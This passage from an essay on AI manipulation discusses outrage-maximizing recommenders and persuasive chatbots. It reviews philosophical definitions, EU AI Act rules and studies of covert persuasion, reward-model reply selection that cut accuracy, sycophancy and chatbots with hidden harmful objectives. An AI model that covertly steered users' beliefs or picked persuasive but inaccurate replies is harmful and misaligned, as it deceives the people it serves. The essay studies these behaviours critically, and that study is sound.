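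Here the careless party is a person who could have taken more care, and carelessness comes in degrees. Suppose Priya, who runs the first video site, sees from the weekly report that the program favors outrage and does nothing about it. Tom, at a rival site, never opens the report. Lena opens it, asks viewers what they want to see, and limits how much outrage the feed can contain. On Baron's account, Priya could be reckless in pursuing something she wants, while Tom is perhaps only negligent. It would be unfair to accuse Lena of either, even if some outrage still reaches viewers.

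Klenk's definition is less favorable to Lena. If she replaces the shouting with kittens, which hold viewers for 13 minutes, she has been careful about their tempers, but she did not choose kittens to show them a reason to stay. For Klenk she is still manipulating them, though he can add that there is little wrong with it. So if "careless designer" is an accusation, it must mean careless about harm or about what viewers would accept, not just about revealing reasons.

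Looking at designers gives the right answer in many ordinary cases, and it shows us whom to complain to. It works less well when responsibility is spread over a large company. One team may choose viewing time as the target because it is easy to measure, another may write a sound program for comparing feeds, and a third may sell the advertisements, all doing their jobs conscientiously. Massimiliano Cappuccio and colleagues argue in Jongepier and Klenk's volume that manipulation by systems that maximise engagement is an emergent phenomenon, more like collective action than the product of one person's intentions. That may excuse individuals too quickly, since someone at the company could usually have asked what the program was doing. Still, it seems viewers can have a complaint even when no one person was careless enough to deserve it.

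### Starting from the viewer

*Manipulation, injustice, and technology* (Klenk, 2022) defines what it takes to be manipulated, rather than what it takes to manipulate. On this account, behaviour, including beliefs and feelings, is manipulated if and only if an injustice explains it in the relevant way. It doesn't matter what sort of thing the influencer is, or whether there is one.

Iago could have manipulated Othello into a true belief, as the version with an unfaithful Desdemona suggested. If Othello had got his false belief from a bad dream, the result would have been tragic, but nobody would say that he had been manipulated. Whether he was manipulated therefore depends on the history of the belief, and in particular on the fact that Iago wronged him.

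A connection with an injustice is enough only if the injustice explains the outcome in the right way. Klenk borrows an example from the philosopher David Enoch in which kidnappers lock a woman in a cellar that contains only a piano. She starts to play out of boredom and comes to love it. The kidnapping is among the causes of her passion, but it doesn't explain it in the right way, since she might have taken to the piano in any similar situation. Klenk leaves open exactly what counts as the right way.

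Technology can contribute to injustices without having intentions, because it makes some actions and beliefs more likely than others. Klenk supposes, for the sake of argument, that people are entitled to the truth. On that assumption, a recommender that makes users more likely to believe falsehoods helps violate that entitlement. A user it has led to believe that the 2020 American election was rigged is a victim of manipulation, even if the recommender cannot manipulate anyone.

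The approach usefully takes the viewers' complaint seriously without assuming that the program has a mind. But it doesn't tell us how to judge the outrage feed until we find an injustice. If the videos are genuine and viewers can leave whenever they like, it isn't obvious which of their rights the site has violated. Othello's case is easier because Iago's manipulative behaviour is itself the injustice. For a machine that can't behave manipulatively, we need to find some other injustice, and people disagree about injustice at least as much as they disagree about manipulation.

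The strongest objection is that an injustice can explain what people do without anyone having manipulated them. Klenk gives the example of a city where low bridges over a road keep some residents from reaching a public beach. These residents have a right to go there, so the bridges contribute to an injustice, and the injustice explains why they stay away. Klenk concludes that the city's architecture manipulates them. It seems much more natural to say that it excludes them, since they still want to go to the beach and may know exactly what is stopping them.

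Someone may not have to suffer an injustice to count as manipulated. Nathan Wildman suggested a case in which Iago and Othello are playing chess. Iago makes a series of moves that look like an attack on one side of the board, Othello defends that side, and Iago wins on the other without wronging anyone. Klenk replies that Othello was fooled but not manipulated, because the rules of chess don't require players to care about each other's reasons. This is plausible but hard to reconcile with his later view that people can manipulate one another even where nobody expects reasons. If they can, one person can successfully manipulate another without doing her any injustice, yet she would not count as manipulated if an injustice were necessary.

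### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

Computer scientists need a way to measure manipulation. Carroll and colleagues describe four features, or axes, from which one might build a definition for AI systems, though they do not offer one themselves. They are interested in systems that behave manipulatively even though their designers did not intend it.

A system has an *incentive* to influence people if doing so raises its score in training. This depends partly on how long a period the score covers. In a variation on the invented example, suppose the outrage feed holds viewers for only 9 minutes a day in the first week, but gives them a taste for outrage, so that it holds them for one more minute a day in each following week. The informative feed always holds them for 10 minutes a day. A program scored on one week will choose the informative feed. Over four weeks, however, the daily averages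 for each week add up to 9 + 10 + 11 + 12 = 42 for the outrage feed and 40 for the informative feed, so a program scored on that total does better by changing what its viewers like.

Carroll and colleagues represent such cases with *causal influence diagrams*, which show a system's decisions, the things they affect, and the score. If a path leads from the decision to the score through the viewer's tastes, the system has an incentive to control those tastes. Engineers can try to remove the path, for instance by penalising such influence, or train the system as if the path did not exist. Carroll and colleagues also find it ironic that scoring recommenders over longer periods, which was partly meant to discourage clickbait, gives a system more opportunity to change its users gradually.

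A system may have an incentive to manipulate people but never discover how to exploit it, so Carroll and colleagues also require *intent*. On their definition, a system intends a behaviour if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects an objective. This requirement is meant to distinguish a system that manipulates people reliably from one that does so once by chance while exploring. They stress that intent in this sense implies nothing about consciousness or moral status, and that designers remain responsible for making their systems safe.

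They mention several ways to define a system's intent precisely. Under Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner's definition, roughly, a system intends an action if it performs the action, had an alternative, and expected no alternative to score better. Under Hal Ashton's definition, which is inspired by criminal law, a system that intends a result must have had alternatives, be able to observe the result, foresee that its action will cause it, and benefit from it. Another test, based on Zachary Kenton and colleagues' definition of agents, is to change how the system's actions affect the world and see whether the system adapts to keep its influence.

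The program in the original example does surprisingly well on these tests for intent. It had two feeds to choose from and picked the one with the higher expected score. It can observe viewing time, it forecasts 14 minutes from its records, and it benefits from those minutes, so on Ashton's version it arguably intends the extra viewing. It does not intend the anger, which it can't observe. It also adapts when the world changes, since reversing the figures reverses its choice. Yet it only compares two averages. Either intent in this sense requires very little, or the tests leave out the planning that Carroll and colleagues wanted to capture.

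The tests are hard to apply to large systems. Most of them require knowing what the system is trying to maximise and what it predicts, and in many systems nobody can observe this directly. Carroll and colleagues hope that methods for examining a model's internal workings will help, but they report no agreed way of measuring intent.

They think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation, because they regard any influence that people know about as either persuasion or coercion. The earlier case of the recovering alcoholic counts against this view. Covertness is also hard to measure, since asking viewers whether they noticed the site making them angrier may itself prompt them to say yes.

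To measure *harm*, one has to compare viewers with how they would otherwise have been, not with how they were before, because people change anyway and a good news site ought to change what they believe. If the comparison is with people who had no recommender, one has to decide what they would have had instead, such as videos in order of date, a random selection, or a competitor's site. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking users what they want, for example how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month, and whether they approve of a change after it has happened. This seems a sensible way to find out whether viewers mind the extra four minutes. It is less reliable once a feed has changed their tastes, because they then judge the change by the tastes it gave them.

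### The European prohibition

Legislators have to choose among these conditions even though philosophers still disagree about them, and different countries have chosen differently. According to Carroll and colleagues, market manipulation is illegal in the United States only if it is intentional, but the United Kingdom does not require intent.

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, prohibits certain uses by AI systems of "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The prohibition applies only if the techniques have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour.

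Under the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, all of the conditions must hold. Somebody must market the system, put it into service or use it, and the system must deploy one of the listed kinds of technique. The technique must distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they make a decision they otherwise would not have made. The distorted behaviour must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to do so.

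The article therefore does not require anyone to aim at the distortion, because the effect is enough. Under the Act's preamble, the company need not have intended the harm either. But manipulative techniques must be "purposefully" manipulative, and the article doesn't specify whether this requires a person's purpose or whether a program's target is enough, so a court would find the case of the mistyped column difficult.

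The Act does not adopt the hidden-influence view either. Subliminal techniques have to escape people's awareness, but the preamble also mentions manipulative techniques that people are aware of and still can't control or resist. So Zaire's knowledge of online marketing would not automatically put her adverts outside the prohibition.

The harm condition excludes far more than the purpose and awareness conditions. An outrage feed that takes up four minutes of people's time a day would almost certainly be legal under this article, whatever its designers intended. A feed might be illegal if it led someone with an eating disorder to increasingly extreme diets because she watched those videos longest.

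## The persuasive chatbot: arguments chosen for their effect

A chatbot writes its own arguments and can answer objections, whereas a recommender system chooses among videos that other people have made. The chatbot therefore looks much more like someone trying to persuade you, which makes it harder to say when it is manipulating anyone.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group spent eight weeks with a chatbot that the researchers had built to argue stealthily against each person's existing view on an economic policy, but only when the topic came up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and each person in one of these groups then had one openly persuasive conversation.

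Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a unit based on how much people's answers vary). The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these shifts are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

The two groups probably differed in how much argument they encountered, as well as in whether they knew what the chatbot was doing. The covert chatbot had to wait for economic policy to come up, and most people presumably don't ask about it very often, while the open conversation was about little else. The comparison therefore doesn't show that hiding an argument makes it weaker.

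The researchers conclude that experiments that assign people to a political debate with a chatbot probably overstate the danger to democracies, because chatbots can't force anyone into one. In a June 2026 study by the UK AI Security Institute, AI systems moved people's views about 5 points more than champion debaters and professional canvassers did, but *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds no evidence of such persuasion outside studies.

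### What the covert chatbot hid

Suppose the policy is a higher minimum wage. Maya, who supports it, asks the covert chatbot to help her plan the staff budget for her café. The chatbot helps, and adds that some small firms cut their employees' hours when wages go up. The same chatbot tells Owen, who opposes the policy, that better-paid staff are less likely to leave.

Maya can read and check the whole argument, but she doesn't know that the chatbot is trying to change her mind, or that it would have argued the other way if she had been on Owen's side. On the hidden-influence view, this is enough to make the covert chatbot's influence manipulative, while the open conversation is not manipulative.

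Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum judge conduct by what it attempts, so the small effect doesn't count against this verdict. They would only have to add that the covert chatbot succeeded in manipulating very few people.

The result is a bigger problem for the idea that hidden influence is dangerous because people can't defend themselves against it. People who knew that the other side was trying to persuade them shifted their views much further. Defenders of the idea can reply that these people knew what the arguments were for, so they could at least decide how much weight to give them. Maya didn't have that chance, which is a good reason to object to what the chatbot did, however little it achieved.

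### Did anyone end up with a faulty belief?

Noggle would ask what the influencer was trying to do to Maya's beliefs. The researchers are the obvious candidates, but they had no need to care what she thought about wages. They wanted to know whether covert persuasion works, and they would have learned as much from a failure as from a success. They were a little like a locksmith paid by a bank to test its safe, who really tries to open it but has no interest in the money.

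The chatbot argued against both Maya and Owen. If there is a right answer about the minimum wage, the chatbot was pushing one of them away from it. A researcher who privately favours the higher wage would have built a program that tries to talk Maya out of an opinion he considers correct. By the influencer-relative standard, this looks like manipulation of Maya but not of Owen, even though the chatbot treated them the same way.

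Noggle can avoid this odd result because his ideals for belief include attending to what is true and relevant. If some firms do cut hours, Maya is better informed after reading about it, whatever she concludes. The researcher may think her new opinion is mistaken without having tried to make her reason badly. On this reading, the verdict depends on whether he expected the chatbot to use sound arguments, and it could be the same for the covert and open conversations.

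Barnhill's definition, taken literally, depends on the result instead. If the arguments were poor, the open conversation probably left more people with faulty beliefs than the covert chatbot did, because it changed more minds. This reverses the ranking that the hidden-influence view suggests. But her condition about self-interest fits political opinions badly. A mistaken opinion about the minimum wage does Maya almost no harm, since her vote is unlikely to decide an election. It is not clear that Barnhill could call even a very misleading chatbot manipulative if it only changed such opinions.

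### Why these arguments?

On Klenk's careless-influence view, we have to ask why Maya read about reduced hours and not about something else. The researchers' curiosity explains why they ran the experiment, but not how the chatbot's arguments were selected.

If the researchers told the chatbot to write whatever would change people's minds, it was manipulative in both conversations, and announcing the purpose of one makes no difference. If they told it to present the best considerations against each person's view, and it did so, neither conversation was manipulative. If a political party used the same chatbot to win votes, its motives would be worse than the researchers', but Maya would read the same sentences, selected in the same way.

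The rule of always taking the other side does not by itself show that the chatbot is manipulative. It does make the chatbot's conclusion depend on the user's opinion instead of the merits of the policy, much as Candidate Green's platform depended on the polls. But a seminar teacher may also argue against whatever her students say, so that they see the case for the other side. She cares whether her students understand the reasons for a conclusion, even though she doesn't mind which conclusion she defends.

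The unmodified chatbot may not have been a neutral source either. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) point out in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* that training a model on people's preferences can reward agreeable replies, which reinforce what users already think. An agreeable chatbot might have told Maya and Owen that they were both right. If so, the covert chatbot could have shown them more of the relevant reasons than the unmodified one would have.

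Klenk sees a related difficulty in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*. He suggests that we can understand text generators as "bullshitters" in Frankfurt's sense, because they produce text without regard for its truth. But then they may all be manipulative, and the definition would no longer separate legitimate uses from illegitimate ones. His other condition helps a little, since an ordinary chatbot has no goal concerning the minimum wage, so it isn't directed at changing Maya's opinion of it. The condition helps less if training has given the chatbot the goal of pleasing her.

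To detect indifference, Klenk tentatively proposes comparing what a system wrote with what it would have written if the aim had been to reveal reasons to this user. A discrepancy would be a sign of manipulation. He doubts that the text alone can settle the question, since "You promised to give it to me!" may be part of a guilt trip or an innocent conversation.

### Persuasion and accuracy

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence about how persuasive chatbots select their arguments. In three experiments, 76,977 adults in the UK discussed political issues, 707 in all, with one of 19 language models. The model tried to persuade each participant of a given position, and participants rated their agreement with it before and after the conversation. The researchers also used another model to assess the accuracy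 of 466,769 of the models' claims. Its ratings agreed fairly closely with those of professional fact-checkers.

The most effective of the eight strategies tested was to offer plenty of facts and evidence. It moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a model told only to be as persuasive as it could. Appeals to the participant's moral values did worse than that basic instruction. Tailoring the conversation to the individual added less than half a point on average.

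Claims were less often accurate when the chatbot used the information strategy, even though giving people facts and evidence looks like rational persuasion. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o used this strategy, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% when it used other strategies. This version was also 3.5 points more persuasive than one from August 2024, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower.

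One of the methods selected replies explicitly for their effect. The researchers trained a second model, called a *reward model*, on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to change the person's mind most. With openly available models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points.

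Such a loss of accuracy is evidence of disregard for reasons because the reason a false claim offers doesn't exist. Suppose a wage rise cost a town 40 jobs. One draft gives Maya this figure, and another says 400. If the reward model predicts that the second draft will move her more, the chatbot sends it. Someone who wanted to show Maya the reasons she has would discard that draft, however well it worked. So if the selection takes her reasons into account, a push for more persuasion should leave accuracy roughly where it was, even if some persuasion is lost. When accuracy falls, it seems that the process did nothing to protect it.

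The evidence is weaker for the information strategy. Its instructions asked for high-quality facts, so whoever wrote them was not indifferent to the truth. But they also led GPT-4o to make more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. A conscientious teacher who had to produce 25 facts in a short conversation would also make more mistakes, because she would soon run out of things she knew well. The loss of accuracy caused by the reward model can't be explained this way, although it was only about 2 claims in 100.

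High accuracy does not show that anyone cares about reasons either, as Green's sound arguments already suggested. Accuracy and persuasiveness can also increase together. Among models the researchers trained for conversation in the same way, the larger ones were more persuasive and more accurate.

Hackenburg and colleagues also told one model to use fabricated information. It made more false claims but was not significantly more persuasive. They take this as some evidence that the inaccuracy is a by-product of persuasive methods and not what makes them work. If they are right, bullshit is a better comparison than lying.

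The finding also makes it harder to call these chatbots manipulative on Noggle's account, since nobody was trying to give participants false beliefs except in that one test. The researchers wanted to know what makes chatbots persuasive and how accurate they are, and they took great care over accuracy. The reward model did not take accuracy into account, but we can't infer either fact from the other. A campaign manager who reads these results and uses such a program anyway, however, knowingly risks misleading voters, which is close to what Baron means by recklessness.

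In the same study, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained a month after a conversation with GPT-4o. If the 21-point shift in the other experiment faded at the same rate, about 8 points would be left, still far more than eight weeks of covert argument produced.

### When people know

*Just the Facts* (2026), a study of conspiracy beliefs, told some participants that the AI would try to persuade them. Their belief in the conspiracy theory still fell by 9.1 points, and the warning did not detectably weaken the effect. Another version removed the instruction to persuade but let the AI offer relevant facts and counterarguments. Belief fell by 11.6 points, again with no detectable weakening of the effect.

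The result of the warning is evidence against the idea that this kind of influence depends on concealment. Strudler's test is whether a process works only because the target doesn't know about it, and by that test the AI was not manipulating these participants. The other result is more interesting for Klenk, because removing the aim to persuade is a rough version of the comparison he recommends. The AI was about as effective without that aim. This doesn't show that the arguments were the same, since that would require comparing the conversations themselves. But it suggests that an AI instructed to persuade may sometimes do much the same thing as one instructed to inform.

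Smith and colleagues found a very different effect of disclosure. In their experiment, 488 people asked a chatbot for advice without knowing that it was pursuing a harmful objective. Some of them used an interface called DISARM, which labelled the chatbot's tactics and explained its hidden incentives during the conversation. These participants' beliefs shifted 78% less towards the chatbot's objective than those of the others.

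The two studies are compatible. DISARM told people not only that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, but also what its goal was and that this could harm them, which is an excellent reason not to take its advice. That chatbot also relied on emotional tactics, whereas the AI in the other study relied largely on evidence. Knowing why someone is flattering you usually makes the flattery less pleasant, but knowing why they are presenting relevant evidence doesn't make it irrelevant.

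Smith and colleagues define AI manipulation as "covertly steering" a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards an objective hidden from the user. This is a version of the hidden-influence view, so it has the same difficulty with cases where people see through the influence. Under this definition, the chatbot stops manipulating participants once DISARM tells them the chatbot's objective, yet Smith and colleagues still call it a manipulative agent. A participant in a preliminary study also knew part of what was happening before the labels explained it, and described "the feeling that it was trying to push me, but I didn't know how".

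Earlier reviews differ on how much concealment matters. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) defines manipulation as covert persuasion that exploits vulnerabilities in people's decision-making, and treats deception as the kind of manipulation that works through false beliefs. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) treats deception and lack of transparency as one mechanism of manipulation, so they are typical of it but not necessary. The paper also claims that deception and lack of transparency always circumvent rational decision-making. That seems too strong, because Maya could think well about the chatbot's argument without knowing why it had appeared.

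In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) distinguishes persuaders, who give people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulators, who deceive people. This is a useful rule of thumb, but the covert chatbot fits both descriptions. It gave people reasons they could inspect, but misled them about why they were getting those reasons.

### What users would endorse

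*Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* (Tarsney 2024) defines manipulation and deception without reference to the system's aims. It counts an AI's statement as manipulative if it leads people away from the choices they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, and as deceptive if it leads them away from the beliefs they would endorse under those conditions. Conditions are semi-ideal when people have all the relevant information and enough time to think about it.

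Tarsney leaves out intent partly because it is so controversial whether AI systems have intentions, but mainly because the practical concern is their effect on people. A system that talks voters into supporting an authoritarian politician is dangerous "regardless of what's going on inside its head". Tarsney also thinks AI systems should meet stricter standards than people. We expect some exaggeration from advertisers and politicians and can allow for it, but a system that talks with millions of people could do much more harm with equally mild methods.

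The conditions are only "semi-ideal" so that researchers could create them, or come close. Researchers could give participants from both persuasive groups balanced evidence on the economic policy and a few days to consider it. If most of those who had changed their minds kept their new opinions, the chatbot had not misled them. If most changed back, it had probably deceived them, and it had manipulated anyone whose vote changed as a result. The open conversation could easily do worse on this test than the covert chatbot, because it had changed more minds and so more people could change back.

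The standard is subjective because it depends on what users themselves would endorse. Tarsney chose this to rule out paternalism. A system that aimed at the beliefs best supported by the evidence might hide a vaccine's side effects so that people would rightly conclude that vaccines are safe. Developers or regulators would also have to decide which beliefs and values to promote. Under Tarsney's standard, Maya and Owen could consider the same evidence, weigh it differently because their values differ, and still disagree without the chatbot having misled either of them.

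However, leaving out intent makes the definition seem too broad in some cases and too narrow in others. A chatbot that gives you the wrong opening hours by mistake has led you away from a belief you would endorse, so it counts as deceiving you. Tarsney is willing to stretch the word this far for AI, but few people would say that a mistaken shop assistant had deceived them. Yet under the same definition, a chatbot would not be manipulating a depressed patient if it framed the figures as Gorin's doctor did, or manipulating Maya if it tried to mislead her and failed.

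Tarsney doubts that honest answers to users' questions would be enough protection. Evans and colleagues (2021) suggested that users could ask a truthful AI whether they would change their minds after a day of independent research. Tarsney replies that people often have no chance to ask, and that a capable system might discourage them from asking or give a misleading answer that isn't false.

Tarsney therefore recommends "extreme transparency", under which anyone who publishes AI-generated content must disclose the model, the prompt and the full unedited output. For the covert chatbot, the prompt would be the most revealing part, because it would show Maya that someone had told the chatbot to argue against her. For a chatbot with a reward model, the prompt might contain only a request for high-quality facts. Readers would learn more from the 11 drafts the chatbot rejected, which would show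 whether it had passed over a more accurate reply for a more effective one.
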